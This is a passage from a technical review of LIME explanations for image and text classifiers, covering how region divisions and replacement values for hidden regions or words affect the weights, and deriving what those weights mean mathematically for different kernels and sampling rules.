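Telnoff and colleagues compared quickshift and SLIC with a plain 4×4 grid and with text boxes, the rectangles that text-recognition software draws around the pieces of text it finds. Rank agreement is the average correlation between the orders in which two runs rank the same regions. It is 1 when the orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The insertion score is high if the classifier's confidence returns quickly when the top regions reappear first on a masked page, and the deletion score is low if confidence drops quickly when the top regions disappear first.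 (The running text of the paper misquotes some deletion scores, and the values here come from its table of results.)

| Division | Rank agreement | R² | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |

Quickshift's ranking of regions is hardly better than chance, even though its deletion score beats the grid's. A random ranking would give equal insertion and deletion scores on average, because both would measure the classifier's confidence with a random part of the page covered. Quickshift's two scores differ by only 0.007, compared with 0.285 for SLIC, 0.463 for the grid and 0.733 for text boxes. The classifier's confidence in these documents apparently collapses soon after black patches appear, wherever they are,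 which would explain quickshift's respectable deletion score.

However, part of the text boxes' success probably comes from a background that always stays intact. The boxes don't cover the rest of the page, so LIME never hides it. When Telnoff and colleagues added the rest of the page as one more region, insertion fell from 0.764 to 0.179 and deletion rose from 0.031 to 0.359, making the ranking worse than a random one. The division with the added region also had the highest R² of the nine they tried, 0.571, so a relatively good fit did not guarantee a useful ranking.

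### Fewer regions or more meaningful ones?

Telnoff and colleagues attribute the advantage of text boxes and grids partly to how well they match a document's layout and partly to their having fewer regions. Their finer grids help separate these two effects. They keep the text boxes whole and divide only the rest of the page, so each row below has the same meaningful units as the row above it but more background pieces.

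| Division | Rank agreement | R² | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text boxes and 4×4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.389 |
| Text boxes and 10×10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 | 0.305 |
| Text boxes and 20×10 grid | 0.688 | 0.266 | 0.218 |
| Text boxes and 30×10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.176 |

Rank agreement falls with every step. With the 10×10 grid it is already below SLIC's, and that division's other scores are also close to SLIC's. Meaningful units evidently don't keep an explanation repeatable once enough other regions surround them. The plain 4×4 grid, which is drawn without regard to the text, had the highest agreement.

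As with words and sentences, smaller units usually have smaller effects, which are more easily obscured by chance errors. Extra regions of blank paper especially harm a ranking because their true effects are nearly equal, so their order depends on chance. Telnoff and colleagues found that more samples raised the agreement for every division, and that divisions with few regions needed fewer samples to reach the same agreement.

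Experiments on photographs suggest the same. When Knab and colleagues matched the number of regions across algorithms and ran LIME 16 times on each image, the weights varied by 0.010 on average with SAM and by 0.011 or 0.012 with the other algorithms. On another network, ResNet-101, SAM's weights varied slightly more than the others. In a separate test without matched numbers of regions, an average of 31.3 weights changed sign during the computation with quickshift, compared with 2.6 with SAM. The researchers attribute this difference to both quickshift's larger number of regions and SAM's more meaningful ones. Most of SAM's apparent stability therefore seems to come from having few regions.

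R² is also hard to compare between divisions with different numbers of regions. A regression without regularisation fits some of the chance variation in its samples, and fits more of it as the number of weights increases. With 1,000 samples and 300 weights, even a classifier that returned random numbers would give an R² of about 0.3. This may be why R² rises again from 0.244 to 0.285 in the finer grids, and why quickshift has a higher R² than SLIC despite its poor ranking. Telnoff and colleagues varied the number of samples from 100 to 8,000 but do not state which number they used for these averages, so the size of the effect is unclear.

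Meaningful regions matter when the purpose is to find out what the classifier uses. Many RVL-CDIP scans carry identification codes that differ systematically between classes, and earlier studies had found that networks use these codes as a shortcut instead of relying on the layout. Telnoff and colleagues looked for the codes in explanations of 60 documents. With text boxes as regions, the code ranked first in 15 documents. With SLIC regions, it ranked in the top five in only 5 of those 15. In the other 10, its average rank was about 39, and in the worst case it ranked 71st, where no reader would notice it.

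They explain that a superpixel tends to merge a code with the paper around it because the code is small. In one of their examples, SLIC instead spread the code over several superpixels, which divided its effect among them. A text box avoids both problems because it fits the code exactly.

The test is small and somewhat one-sided, because it uses only the 15 documents in which text boxes ranked the code first and doesn't check how text boxes did where SLIC ranked it first. Telnoff and colleagues also didn't cover the code in these documents to check that the prediction depended on it. Still, a drop from first place to 39th is too large to dismiss, and anyone who relied on SLIC would have missed a known flaw in the data.

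The 4×4 grid, the most repeatable division, would probably have hidden it too, because each cell covers a sixteenth of the page and a high weight for the top right corner could come from the code, the date or the letterhead. Telnoff and colleagues did not include the grid in this test. Treating the whole image as a single region gives perfectly repeatable explanations that contain no information. It makes more sense to start from the units that might matter, such as text boxes for a form or whole objects for a photograph, and to merge the background into a few large regions. Even that needs checking on the data at hand, given what happened when the rest of the page became a single region. If the explanation still changes from run to run, drawing more samples is better than using coarser regions that hide which part of the image mattered.

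### What no division can show

Some properties of an image, such as the sepia tone in Ribeiro and colleagues' example, do not belong to any one region. Suppose the dog picture has this tone, and the classifier's probability for "retro" is 0.9 as long as any visible part of the image is sepia. Hiding half of the regions leaves the tone in the other half, so nearly every perturbed sample gets 0.9. All the weights come out at zero, and the intercept is 0.9.

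The explanation could be more misleading for a classifier whose output rises in proportion to the share of the image that is sepia. Each region then gets a weight proportional to its area, and the surrogate fits with an R² of 1. If the lawn is the largest region, it gets the largest weight, and a reader will conclude that the classifier associates grass with old photographs. Superpixels, text boxes and SAM outlines all have this problem, because they only allow parts of the image to be hidden. Converting the whole photograph to neutral grey and running the classifier again would reveal the dependence on tone.

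The same applies to blur, the noise of a particular camera, and anything else spread over the whole picture. The weights also cannot show whether the classifier depends on how parts are arranged, such as the features of a face, because a sample can hide the dog's eyes but cannot move them below its nose.

A region's high weight does not show which of its properties mattered. Hiding the striped flank of the zebra cross removes its stripes, colour and outline together. To test whether the stripes were responsible, someone would have to paint over them and leave the rest of the animal unchanged.

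## What takes the place of a word or region that is removed?

Many text classifiers accept strings of any length, so they can still classify a review after the word "the" is deleted. Image classifiers usually need a value for every pixel. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, explain that convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier, slide small filters across the picture and cannot skip a missing region. To "remove" a dog, LIME has to cover it with other pixel values, and the classifier responds to those values as well as to the dog's absence. Sokol and Flach attribute this difference between text and images to the classifiers, not to the interpretable representation.

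### Painting over a region

By default, the lime library fills a removed superpixel with its mean colour. Sokol and Flach give an example in which this hides almost nothing. Inception v3 labels a photograph "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83%. The probability is still 77% when they fill every region but one with its mean colour, but it falls to 9% when they black out the same regions. The hidden regions together therefore seem to contribute either 6 or 74 percentage points, depending only on the colour used to hide them.

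The drop to 9% also overstates how much information the black removed. For the same example, *LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) reports that the classifier gave the blacked-out version a 59% probability of being a Siberian husky and 17% of being a chihuahua. The classifier still recognised a dog, and most of the lost probability went to a breed that looks very similar.

Mean colours leave the dog recognisable partly because regions tend to follow the edges of objects, so neighbouring regions have different mean colours and the main outlines survive. Regions of nearly uniform colour also barely change. In the picture of a dog on a lawn, a patch of clear sky painted in its mean colour still looks like clear sky. Even if a classifier depended entirely on the sky, its output would stay the same and the sky would get a weight of about zero. This makes lime's defaults, quickshift and mean colour,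 a poor combination. Quickshift tends to produce many small regions, which are usually more uniform, so painting them in their mean colours hides less.

Sokol and Flach tested this on 100 random photographs from ImageNet. They cut each into between 5 and 40 regions and hid a growing number of them, using 20 random patterns for each number. They compared eight replacements: black, white, red, green, blue, pink, a random colour for each region, and the mean colour. They measured the squared change in the probability of the original top class. Mean colour changed this probability least, and its gap from the others widened as the regions got smaller. The other seven gave very similar results. Sokol and Flach conclude that users should avoid mean colour.

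That seems right, but the test can't show which replacement is best. A large change in output can mean that the replacement hid information or that it added something strange. A single fixed colour hides the edges between neighbouring hidden regions, but the border between hidden and visible regions remains. Using one colour also assumes that the classifier doesn't associate it with any class.

Blur and noise are two other options. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, compared them with grey and with inpainting, in which a generative model fills a hole with plausible content. They covered the bird in each of 1,000 photographs and counted how often Inception v3 still named its class correctly:

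| What covers the bird | Still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainting | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Blur is clearly the weakest, since it preserves the rough shape and colours of the bird. In a separate set of 2,000 photographs, the correct class still had an average probability of 0.32 after the whole image was blurred. The lowest score isn't necessarily the best, because a classifier may be able to identify a seabird from the sea, and a perfect removal of the bird wouldn't change that. Noise may score lower than inpainting because it disturbs the classifier's use of the background.

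### When the classifier responds to the paint

Another of Agarwal and Nguyen's photographs shows a freight car, which the network ResNet-50 recognises with a probability of 0.83. Covering part of the car with a grey square lowers this to 0.39. Greying out superpixels in the background, with the car still in view, lowers it to 0.003, which, taken at face value, would suggest that the background matters more to the prediction than the car does.

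A likelier explanation is that the grey patches changed the prediction. Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias, meaning a shift in predictions caused by how missing features are represented rather than by their absence. Agarwal and Nguyen found signs of it when they ran LIME with grey patches on 200 photographs, using 500 perturbed samples for each. Patchy grey images look a bit like jigsaw puzzles, and the classifier assigned about 20.5% of the samples to three of ImageNet's 1,000 classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom). If the predictions were evenly spread, those three classes would get 0.3%.

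Jain and colleagues measured the bias on 10,000 ImageNet photographs by blacking out squares of 16 by 16 pixels. ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards mazes, crossword puzzles and cartons, even when they blacked out the least conspicuous squares first. Once a quarter of the image was black, the new predictions were largely unrelated to the picture. This is a serious problem for LIME, which often hides about half of an image. Filling the squares with the dataset's average colour, random colours or random noise gave similar results, as did removing superpixels instead of squares. Blurring reduced the bias but left some of the hidden information in the image.

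They then ran LIME with eight fill colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to zero or full strength, and compared the sets of top-ranked regions for every pair of colours. On ResNet-50, the sets agreed hardly more than random sets would. This is compatible with the similar results for fixed colours in Sokol and Flach's test, because two colours can lower the output equally on average and still produce different top-ranked regions in a particular photograph.

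### Dropping patches, retraining and correcting the output

Vision transformers can process an image with regions left out altogether. A vision transformer cuts the image into squares and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that includes the square's position. Its later layers can process any number of tokens, so Jain and colleagues deleted the tokens of hidden squares and passed on the rest, with their original positions. The transformer usually kept its prediction even after losing large parts of the image, and when the prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one.

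This method uses no fill colour, so explanations cannot vary with it, but that consistency isn't evidence that they are correct. The transformer was also much less biased than ResNet-50 when Jain and colleagues painted the squares black, so part of the improvement comes from the type of network. Superpixels rarely line up with the squares, so Jain and colleagues dropped every square that a hidden superpixel touched, which removes somewhat more than intended. Dropping tokens also requires access to the inside of the classifier, so LIME is no longer model-agnostic.

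Retraining is another remedy. When Jain and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on images with half of the squares blacked out, its predictions became much more stable when parts of an image were hidden. But retraining produces a different classifier, and explanations of it may not hold for the original.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, tried to correct the output instead. They measure missingness bias by comparing how often the classifier predicts each class before and after random hiding:

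bias = Σ p′(c) · log( p′(c) / p(c) ).

Here p(c) is the share of intact inputs that the classifier assigns to class c, p′(c) is the share after hiding, and the sum runs over all classes. Suppose a classifier calls half of a set of brain scans "tumour" and half "healthy". If hiding patches changes the shares to 10% "tumour" and 90% "healthy", the bias is 0.37 with natural logarithms. If hiding causes equal numbers of errors in both directions, the bias is zero, so a low bias doesn't guarantee reliable predictions for individual scans.

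Sridhar and colleagues' method, MCal, replaces the classifier's raw class scores z with Wz + b. It chooses W and b so that the corrected prediction for a damaged input matches the original prediction for the intact one as often as possible. With two classes, W and b contain only six numbers in total. In tests on medical images, medical exam questions and tables of patient data, MCal reduced the bias in all three areas and often did better than retraining. Other replacement values helped only in some cases. On two of the tabular datasets, a classifier with built-in support for missing values was more biased when it used that support.

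It is surprising that such a small correction works, and its success suggests that much of the bias is a general push towards certain classes. But the correction's target is questionable, because MCal counts "healthy" as an error even when the hidden patches contain the tumour and "healthy" is a reasonable answer. The bias itself is probably real, since Sridhar and colleagues still found the drift towards "healthy" when they avoided hiding the central patches, where tumours are most likely. They also report that LIME's top-ranked regions alone preserved the prediction better with MCal. This could happen without any improvement in the ranking, because MCal is designed to preserve predictions on damaged images.

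### Painting in plausible content

Inpainting is meant to avoid the bias by making every perturbed sample look like an ordinary photograph. Agarwal and Nguyen's variant, LIME-G, hides the same superpixels as LIME but fills them with the output of DeepFill, a network trained to restore missing parts of photographs. They compared the two methods on 2,000 photographs from ImageNet and 2,000 from Places365, a collection of scenes. As with the scanned documents, a lower deletion score is better. The localisation error is the share of images in which a box drawn from the explanation does not match the marked object.

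| Method | Deletion, ImageNet | Deletion, Places365 | Localisation error, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, grey | 0.136 | 0.192 | 28.1% |
| LIME-G | 0.117 | 0.158 | 26.6% |
| Random explanation | 0.208 | 0.215 | not given |

The gains are modest but consistent on these measures. A further test of whether the classifier could recognise the object from the most important rectangle alone showed no clear difference. LIME-G's explanations also varied less between random sets of samples. A photograph of a kuvasz, a white dog, suggests why. The grey samples got probabilities near zero whichever regions were hidden, which leaves the regression little variation to fit. The inpainted samples mostly kept high probabilities, except when the dog's eye was missing.

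Inpainting can also fail when only the object is visible and the background must be filled in. DeepFill replaced birds with background well, but when given only the bird, it painted feathers and beaks into the surroundings. LIME hides regions at random, so it will often leave the inpainter with this harder task. Agarwal and Nguyen found that LIME-G was more repeatable than plain LIME mainly for scenes, close-ups and tiny objects, and less repeatable for many birds and medium-sized objects.

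### Deleting, masking or replacing a word

For text, the usual options are to delete the word, replace it with a placeholder or mask token, or replace it with another word generated by a language model. Deletion adds no new tokens, but it moves the remaining words together and often breaks the grammar. A placeholder keeps the remaining words in position, as with lime's position features, but it may never have appeared in the classifier's training data.

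Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, tested the third option, mostly by removing one word at a time. The method they examined, input marginalization, asks the language model BERT for likely words to fill the gap. It then averages the classifier's outputs for these words, weighted by how likely BERT considers each one. Earlier work had found this better than using placeholders. Pham and colleagues suspected that the evaluation favoured it, because the test also replaced words with BERT's suggestions. They repeated the test on film reviews and added a version that deletes words. The numbers are deletion scores, so lower is better:

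| How the explanation removes a word | Score when the test deletes words | Score when the test uses BERT's words |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.424 | 0.507 |
| Padding token | 0.437 | 0.497 |
| Unknown-word token | 0.446 | 0.505 |
| BERT's suggestions | 0.473 | 0.492 |

Deletion ranks first in one test and last in the other, and BERT's suggestions do the reverse. A deletion score is therefore weak evidence about which replacement is better when the test uses the same replacement as one of the methods being compared. The same effect probably put LIME-G at a disadvantage, since Agarwal and Nguyen's deletion test set pixels to zero, which in their set-up means LIME's grey. Pham and colleagues then used a test that trains new classifiers on texts without the top-ranked words, and found no evidence that BERT's suggestions were better than deletion.

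Pham and colleagues traced part of the problem to predictable words. In "a group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997 when that word is hidden. Suppose a classifier outputs 0.9 with "hot" and 0.2 with any other word there. Deleting "hot" might show an effect of 0.7. Averaging over BERT's suggestions gives 0.9997 × 0.9 + 0.0003 × 0.2, which is about 0.8998, so the measured effect is only 0.0002. The word appears irrelevant because BERT almost always fills the gap with "hot" again. Scores for such words stayed near zero even when the researchers randomised the weights in the classifier's last layer.

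The results for LIME were more favourable. Pham and colleagues replaced each hidden word with BERT's most probable prediction, and the explanations improved consistently in several of the retraining tests, but not in how well they matched the words people had highlighted. In their set-up, LIME's samples lack half of the words on average, which distorts the text much more than removing a single word, so natural replacements have more to correct. Predictable words remain a problem, because if BERT restores a hidden word such as "hot", the vector records a 0 for a word that is still in the text.

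### True to the model or true to the data?

These results are part of a wider dispute about what question an explanation should answer. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue for replacements that keep inputs close to the classifier's training data, partly because explanations should mean what readers take them to mean. Someone who reads that the background matters to the freight-car prediction will not think this refers to the classifier's reaction to grey patches.

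The objection is that a natural fill-in brings in knowledge the classifier may not have. Suppose a classifier recognises "boat" only by the water, with an output of 0.9 if there is water and 0.1 if there isn't. An inpainter that sees a boat paints water beneath it nine times out of ten. If both are hidden, it paints water half of the time. The average outputs are:

| Visible regions | Grey fill | Inpainting |
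|---|---|---|
| Boat and water | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Water only | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Boat only | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.5 |

If all four cases count equally, a linear surrogate for the grey samples gives the water a weight of 0.8 and the boat 0. With inpainting, the water gets 0.24 and the boat 0.16, although the classifier ignores the boat completely. The boat's weight comes from the inpainter, which has learned that boats float on water. (The example assumes that the classifier treats grey simply as "no water", which the experiments on missingness bias give reason to doubt.)

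In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues studied this conflict for Shapley values and linear models on tabular data. One approach fills in missing features without regard to the known ones. This can create impossible inputs, but only features that the model uses get credit. The other fills them in according to their correlations with the known features, so a feature can get credit for what it reveals about others. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The second approach also gave credit to body mass index, which the model did not use.

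Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the explanation's purpose. Loan applicants want to know what would change the bank's decision, so the explanation should be true to the model. In a test on loan data, changing the features ranked highest by the first approach lowered the predicted risk of default much more than changing those ranked highest by the second. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug's success cares less about one particular model. When Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the second approach found more of the 40 than the first.

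Not everyone accepts this division. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) argues that the correlation-based values are true to both the data and the model, but still prefers the other kind for use in court. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) accepts impossible inputs, such as teenage grandmothers, when the aim is to reconstruct the model's decision boundary. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (June 2026) still described the choice as controversial.

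LIME is usually used to find out what a particular classifier relies on, which favours replacements that are true to the model. This argument is weaker for an image network than for a linear model on tabular data, because a linear model applies the same coefficients even to impossible inputs, while an image network may respond to grey patches in ways that have little to do with how it treats ordinary photographs. Using only one replacement is therefore risky. An analyst can run LIME with each of two or three fixed colours and once with inpainting. If a region's weight changes greatly with the colour, the colour itself is probably affecting the result. If the weight is high for every colour but disappears with inpainting, the analyst should look at the inpainted samples, because the inpainting model may have painted the same thing back.

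## What do the weights measure?

According to the LIME library's readme, users should read a weight as the effect of removing a word. This reading is correct when every word contributes a fixed amount regardless of the other words. When words interact, removing the same word has different effects in different perturbed samples, and the regression combines these effects into a single number. That number depends on which samples go into the regression and how much each one counts.

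### A difference between two averages

In the simplest version of the procedure, a fair coin decides whether each feature stays, and there is no locality kernel, no limit on the number of features and no penalty on large weights. The surrogate is g(z′) = w₀ + Σ wⱼzⱼ, where zⱼ is 1 if feature j is present and 0 if it isn't. With a very large number of samples, the weight of feature j follows in four steps:

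1. The coins are independent, so the features are uncorrelated, and least squares can find each weight separately as wⱼ = Cov(zⱼ, f) / Var(zⱼ).
2. The variance of a fair coin is ½ × ½ = ¼.
3. Let M₁ be the classifier's average output over samples with feature j, and M₀ its average over samples without it. The covariance is ½M₁ − ½ × ½(M₁ + M₀) = ¼(M₁ − M₀).
4. Dividing gives wⱼ = M₁ − M₀.

The weight is the mean output with the feature (M₁) minus the mean output without it (M₀). With a limited number of samples, the estimated weight varies randomly around this value. In *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) get the same result for images when the kernel is so wide that all samples count equally. They write it as twice the difference between M₁ and the overall average, which is equivalent because the overall average lies halfway between M₁ and M₀.

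Take the text "not good film" and a classifier that outputs the following probabilities of a positive review. The word "film" has no effect.

| | Without "good" | With "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Without "not" | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| With "not" | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Three words have eight subsets, and using each subset once gives the same proportions as a very large number of coin flips. The weights are:

- "not": (0.4 + 0.2)/2 − (0.5 + 0.9)/2 = −0.40
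- "good": (0.9 + 0.2)/2 − (0.5 + 0.4)/2 = +0.10
- "film": 0.5 − 0.5 = 0

The average output is 0.5. Each word is present in half of the subsets, so the intercept is 0.5 − ½ × (−0.40 + 0.10) = 0.65. The surrogate differs from the classifier's output by 0.15 on every subset, which gives a mean squared error of 0.0225. The variance of the outputs is 0.065, so R² is 1 − 0.0225/0.065, or about 0.65.

According to these weights, "good" raises the score. But in the full text it lowers the score, from 0.4 for "not film" to 0.2 for "not good film". A reader who follows the readme would expect the score to fall from 0.2 to 0.1 when "good" is deleted, but it doubles to 0.4.

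The regression is correct. Adding "good" changes the score by +0.4 when "not" is absent and by −0.2 when "not" is present, and +0.10 is the average of the two. In general, M₁ − M₀ is the average effect of adding the feature over all combinations of the other features. If "not" is present in a share p of those combinations, the average effect of "good" is 0.4 − 0.6p, which is positive when p is below two thirds. Under fair coins p is one half, but in the text being explained p is 1, so adding "good" there lowers the score by 0.2.

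The weight of "not", −0.40, has the correct sign but is too small in magnitude. Deleting "not" from the full text raises the score by 0.7, from 0.2 to 0.9.

### What the kernel changes

The locality kernel is meant to reduce this problem by giving more weight to samples that resemble the original. For both text and images, the library's default measure of resemblance is the cosine distance between a sample's 0/1 vector and the original's all-ones vector.

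Suppose s of d features are missing. The dot product of the two vectors is then d − s, the number of features still present. The sample's vector has length √(d − s) and the original's has length √d. The cosine of the angle between them is therefore (d − s) / (√(d − s) × √d) = √(1 − s/d), and the distance is

D = 1 − √(1 − s/d).

Only the number of missing features enters this formula. It also gives a distance of 1 for an empty sample, which has no angle.

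Ribeiro and colleagues define the kernel as exp(−D²/σ²), but the LIME source code takes the square root of this expression, which makes the kernel wider for the same value of σ. For images, the code uses a width of 0.25, which corresponds to σ = 0.35 in the paper. For text, it multiplies the distance by 100 and uses a width of 25, which gives the same kernel.

| Share of features missing | Kernel weight in the library | Published formula with σ = 0.25 |
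|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 25% | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 100% | 0.0003 | 0.0000001 |

A copy with half of its words or regions missing still counts half as much as the intact original, so the explanation is "local" only in a loose sense.

In the three-word example, the library's kernel gives a sample weight of 1 to the full text, 0.76 to each subset of two words, 0.24 to each single word, and 0.0003 to the empty text. Repeating the regression on the eight subsets with these sample weights gives word weights of −0.56 for "not", −0.06 for "good" and −0.005 for "film", with an intercept of 0.88. The weighted R² rises to 0.83. "Good" now has the correct sign, but its weight is less than a third of its effect in the full text, which is −0.20.

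The difference between weighted averages equals the regression weight only when the features are uncorrelated, and here the kernel makes them correlated. The weighted average output is 0.454 with "good" and 0.419 without it, a difference of +0.03, which again has the wrong sign. Subsets of two words count heavily, and a pair that lacks "good" must contain "not". By kernel weight, "not" is present in 81% of the samples without "good" but in only 64% of those with it. The difference therefore attributes to "good" some of the effect of removing "not", and the regression corrects for this.

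Other kernel widths give other explanations of the same prediction:

| Kernel width in the library | "not" | "good" | "film" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.70 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 (default) | −0.56 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| 0.4 | −0.50 | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| No kernel | −0.40 | +0.10 | 0.00 |

With a very narrow kernel, only the full text and the copies missing one word count, so each weight is the effect of deleting that word from the full text. With a wide kernel, each weight is the effect of deleting the word averaged over all combinations of the other words. The weight of "good" changes sign at a kernel width of about 0.4. ELI5's documentation warns that neighbourhoods of different sizes can produce opposite explanations, and this happens here with only three words.

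For images, a change of sign can remove a region from the explanation, because the LIME library's display function highlights by default at most five superpixels, all with positive weights. A region that behaves like "good" could be highlighted without a kernel, but would be left out at the default kernel width.

### Which samples go into the regression

The calculations so far use every subset once. The library's code instead samples subsets, with one rule for text and another for images. Under both rules, the sample includes one intact copy of the input.

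For text, the library draws the number of words to remove uniformly, from one to all of them, and then picks that many words at random. In a text of 50 words, about 10% of the samples are missing five words or fewer. For images, it keeps each superpixel with probability 1/2. With 50 superpixels, the default 1,000 samples will almost certainly include no copy missing five or fewer, apart from the original. A narrower kernel can't make up for this, because it only changes the weights of samples already drawn.

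For very short texts, the text rule can give weight to a word that the classifier ignores. In the three-word example, one third of the samples lack one word, one third lack two and one third are empty. The full text occurs once among 5,000 samples, too rarely to matter. Without a kernel, the weights are −0.30 for "not", +0.20 for "good" and +0.10 for "film". The classifier ignores "film", but the word gets a positive weight because samples that contain it almost never contain both "not" and "good", the combination with the lowest score. Only the full text has all three words. With the library's kernel, the weights are about −0.45, +0.05 and +0.10, so "film" appears to matter more than "good".

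This problem fades as texts get longer, because more samples then contain both "not" and "good" while lacking other words. Suppose the same classifier scores a review of several hundred words, and only "not" and "good" affect the result. The library's text rule and kernel give "good" a weight of about +0.02 and "not" about −0.48. The effect of "good" in the full text is still −0.20, so its weight again has the wrong sign, whereas the kernel produced the correct sign with eight equally frequent subsets.

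When coin flips decide which regions are present, the weight is even closer to the plain average. Suppose two of 50 superpixels interact as "not" and "good" do. Nearly all samples have about half the regions present, and near that point one extra region raises the kernel weight by only about 7%. This raises p, the share of combinations in which the other region is present, from 50% to about 52%. The region corresponding to "good" gets a weight of 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.52, or about +0.09, compared with +0.10 without the kernel. For images, the default kernel therefore makes little difference, and the weights mostly describe how the classifier behaves when about half the picture is missing.

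MPS-LIME, a 2020 variant by Shi, Zhang and Fan, draws connected groups of neighbouring superpixels instead of flipping a separate coin for each one. A sample is then more likely to contain a whole head or wheel, and the classifier is more likely to behave as it does on real images. But neighbours also tend to appear and disappear together, which makes their effects harder to separate. If two regions are in the same state in 80% of the samples, their correlation is 0.6, and the chance error of each weight is 25% larger than with independent coins. If they were always in the same state, no number of samples could separate their effects.

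### Exact results for large samples

Damien Garreau and his co-authors have worked out the weights mathematically for all three kinds of data. For images, Garreau and Mardaoui assume that the classifier's output is bounded (as a probability always is), that independent fair coins decide which superpixels stay, and that the regression has no penalty and no limit on the number of features. As the number of samples grows, the weights then settle at

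wⱼ = (1/c) × [ σ₁ E(πf) + σ₂ E(πzⱼf) + σ₃ Σ E(πzₖf) ].

Here E is the average over all possible samples, π is a sample's kernel weight, and the sum runs over all features k other than j. The constants c, σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃ depend only on the number of features and the kernel width. With three features and a width of 0.25, they are 0.0355, −0.346, 0.356 and 0.073. For "good", the first two averages are 0.222 and 0.157 and the sum is 0.258. The formula then gives −0.06, the same as the regression. The last term corrects for the correlation that the kernel creates. As the kernel widens, σ₃ goes to zero, leaving the difference of means.

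Leaving out the penalty changes the weights little at the default settings. The library's final fit is a ridge regression with a penalty of 1, which shrinks the weights by about 1% with 1,000 coin-flip samples.

The theorem also gives a number of samples that guarantees a given accuracy, but this bound is far too pessimistic to use. It grows with d⁷ and with e^(4/ν²), where d is the number of superpixels and ν is the kernel width. For 50 superpixels, the default width, an error of at most 0.1 and 95% confidence, the bound is about 4 × 10⁴² samples, ignoring a constant factor. Garreau and Mardaoui acknowledge that the bound is poor when there are many superpixels or the kernel is narrow. In their test on a handwritten digit, the weights from 1,000 samples were already close to the predicted values.

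One consequence of the formula is that explanations add up. If a classifier's output is the sum of two functions, its weights are the sums of the weights for each function. A random forest averages its trees, so its explanation is the average of the trees' explanations, apart from sampling noise and the small effect of the penalty. The same property shows how an interaction enters the weights. The score in the three-word example equals

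0.5 − 0.1 × not + 0.4 × good − 0.6 × not × good,

where each word stands for 1 if present and 0 if absent. Without a kernel, the regression divides the last term equally, adding −0.3 to each word's weight. That turns −0.1 into −0.40 and +0.4 into +0.10.

Classifiers without interactions are easy to explain. Suppose an image classifier multiplies each pixel value by a coefficient and adds up the results, and removed pixels are replaced with black (zero). Removing a superpixel then always subtracts the sum of its pixel values times their coefficients, and this sum is the superpixel's weight. Since the surrogate can reproduce such a classifier exactly, neither the kernel nor the sampling rule affects the weights. With mean-colour replacement, however, the weight measures only how the pixels differ from the superpixel's average. A superpixel whose pixels all have the same coefficient gets a weight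 of zero, however bright it is.

Garreau and Mardaoui found experimentally that, for smooth nonlinear classifiers, LIME's weight for each superpixel resembles the sum of the integrated gradients within it. The integrated gradients method adds up a classifier's gradients along a path from a blank image to the original.

The results for tabular data came first. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) showed that, for a linear function, LIME's weights are proportional to the gradient, so the method finds the features that matter, but that poorly chosen parameters can make it miss important ones. The difference from linear image classifiers probably comes from the interpretable representation. According to the LIME documentation, the library by default sorts each column of numbers into quartiles, and the surrogate uses only whether a value falls in the same quartile as the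 original. The surrogate therefore can't reproduce even a linear function exactly, and settings such as the kernel width affect the weights.

Mardaoui and Garreau proved the corresponding result for text in 2021. It also requires a bounded output and a large number of samples, but the constants differ because the text rule draws the number of removals uniformly. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) applies the result to a classifier based on attention, which sets how much each token contributes to a transformer's internal summary of the text. The derivation assumes that no word occurs twice and that the text is much shorter than the classifier's maximum input length. Under these assumptions, LIME's weights closely follow the attention scores after rescaling and shifting, but they also depend on the classifier's last layer. A word with a high attention score can get a weight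 near zero if the last layer cancels its contribution. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* counts this as an advantage over using the attention scores as an explanation.

A word can also have a weight near zero when it contributes about as much as the unknown-word token that replaces it. The theoretical values agreed well with the library's output at default settings.

### A kernel that yields Shapley values

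Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, asked which kernel would make the weights of a linear surrogate equal to Shapley values. Their answer is the basis of Kernel SHAP. For a sample with k of d features present, the kernel weight is

π = (d − 1) / [ C(d, k) × k × (d − k) ],

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from d. The formula divides by zero when no feature or every feature is present. Kernel SHAP treats these two weights as infinite, which means that the surrogate must match the classifier exactly on the empty input and on the intact one. It also uses neither a penalty nor a limit on the number of features, since either could change the weights.

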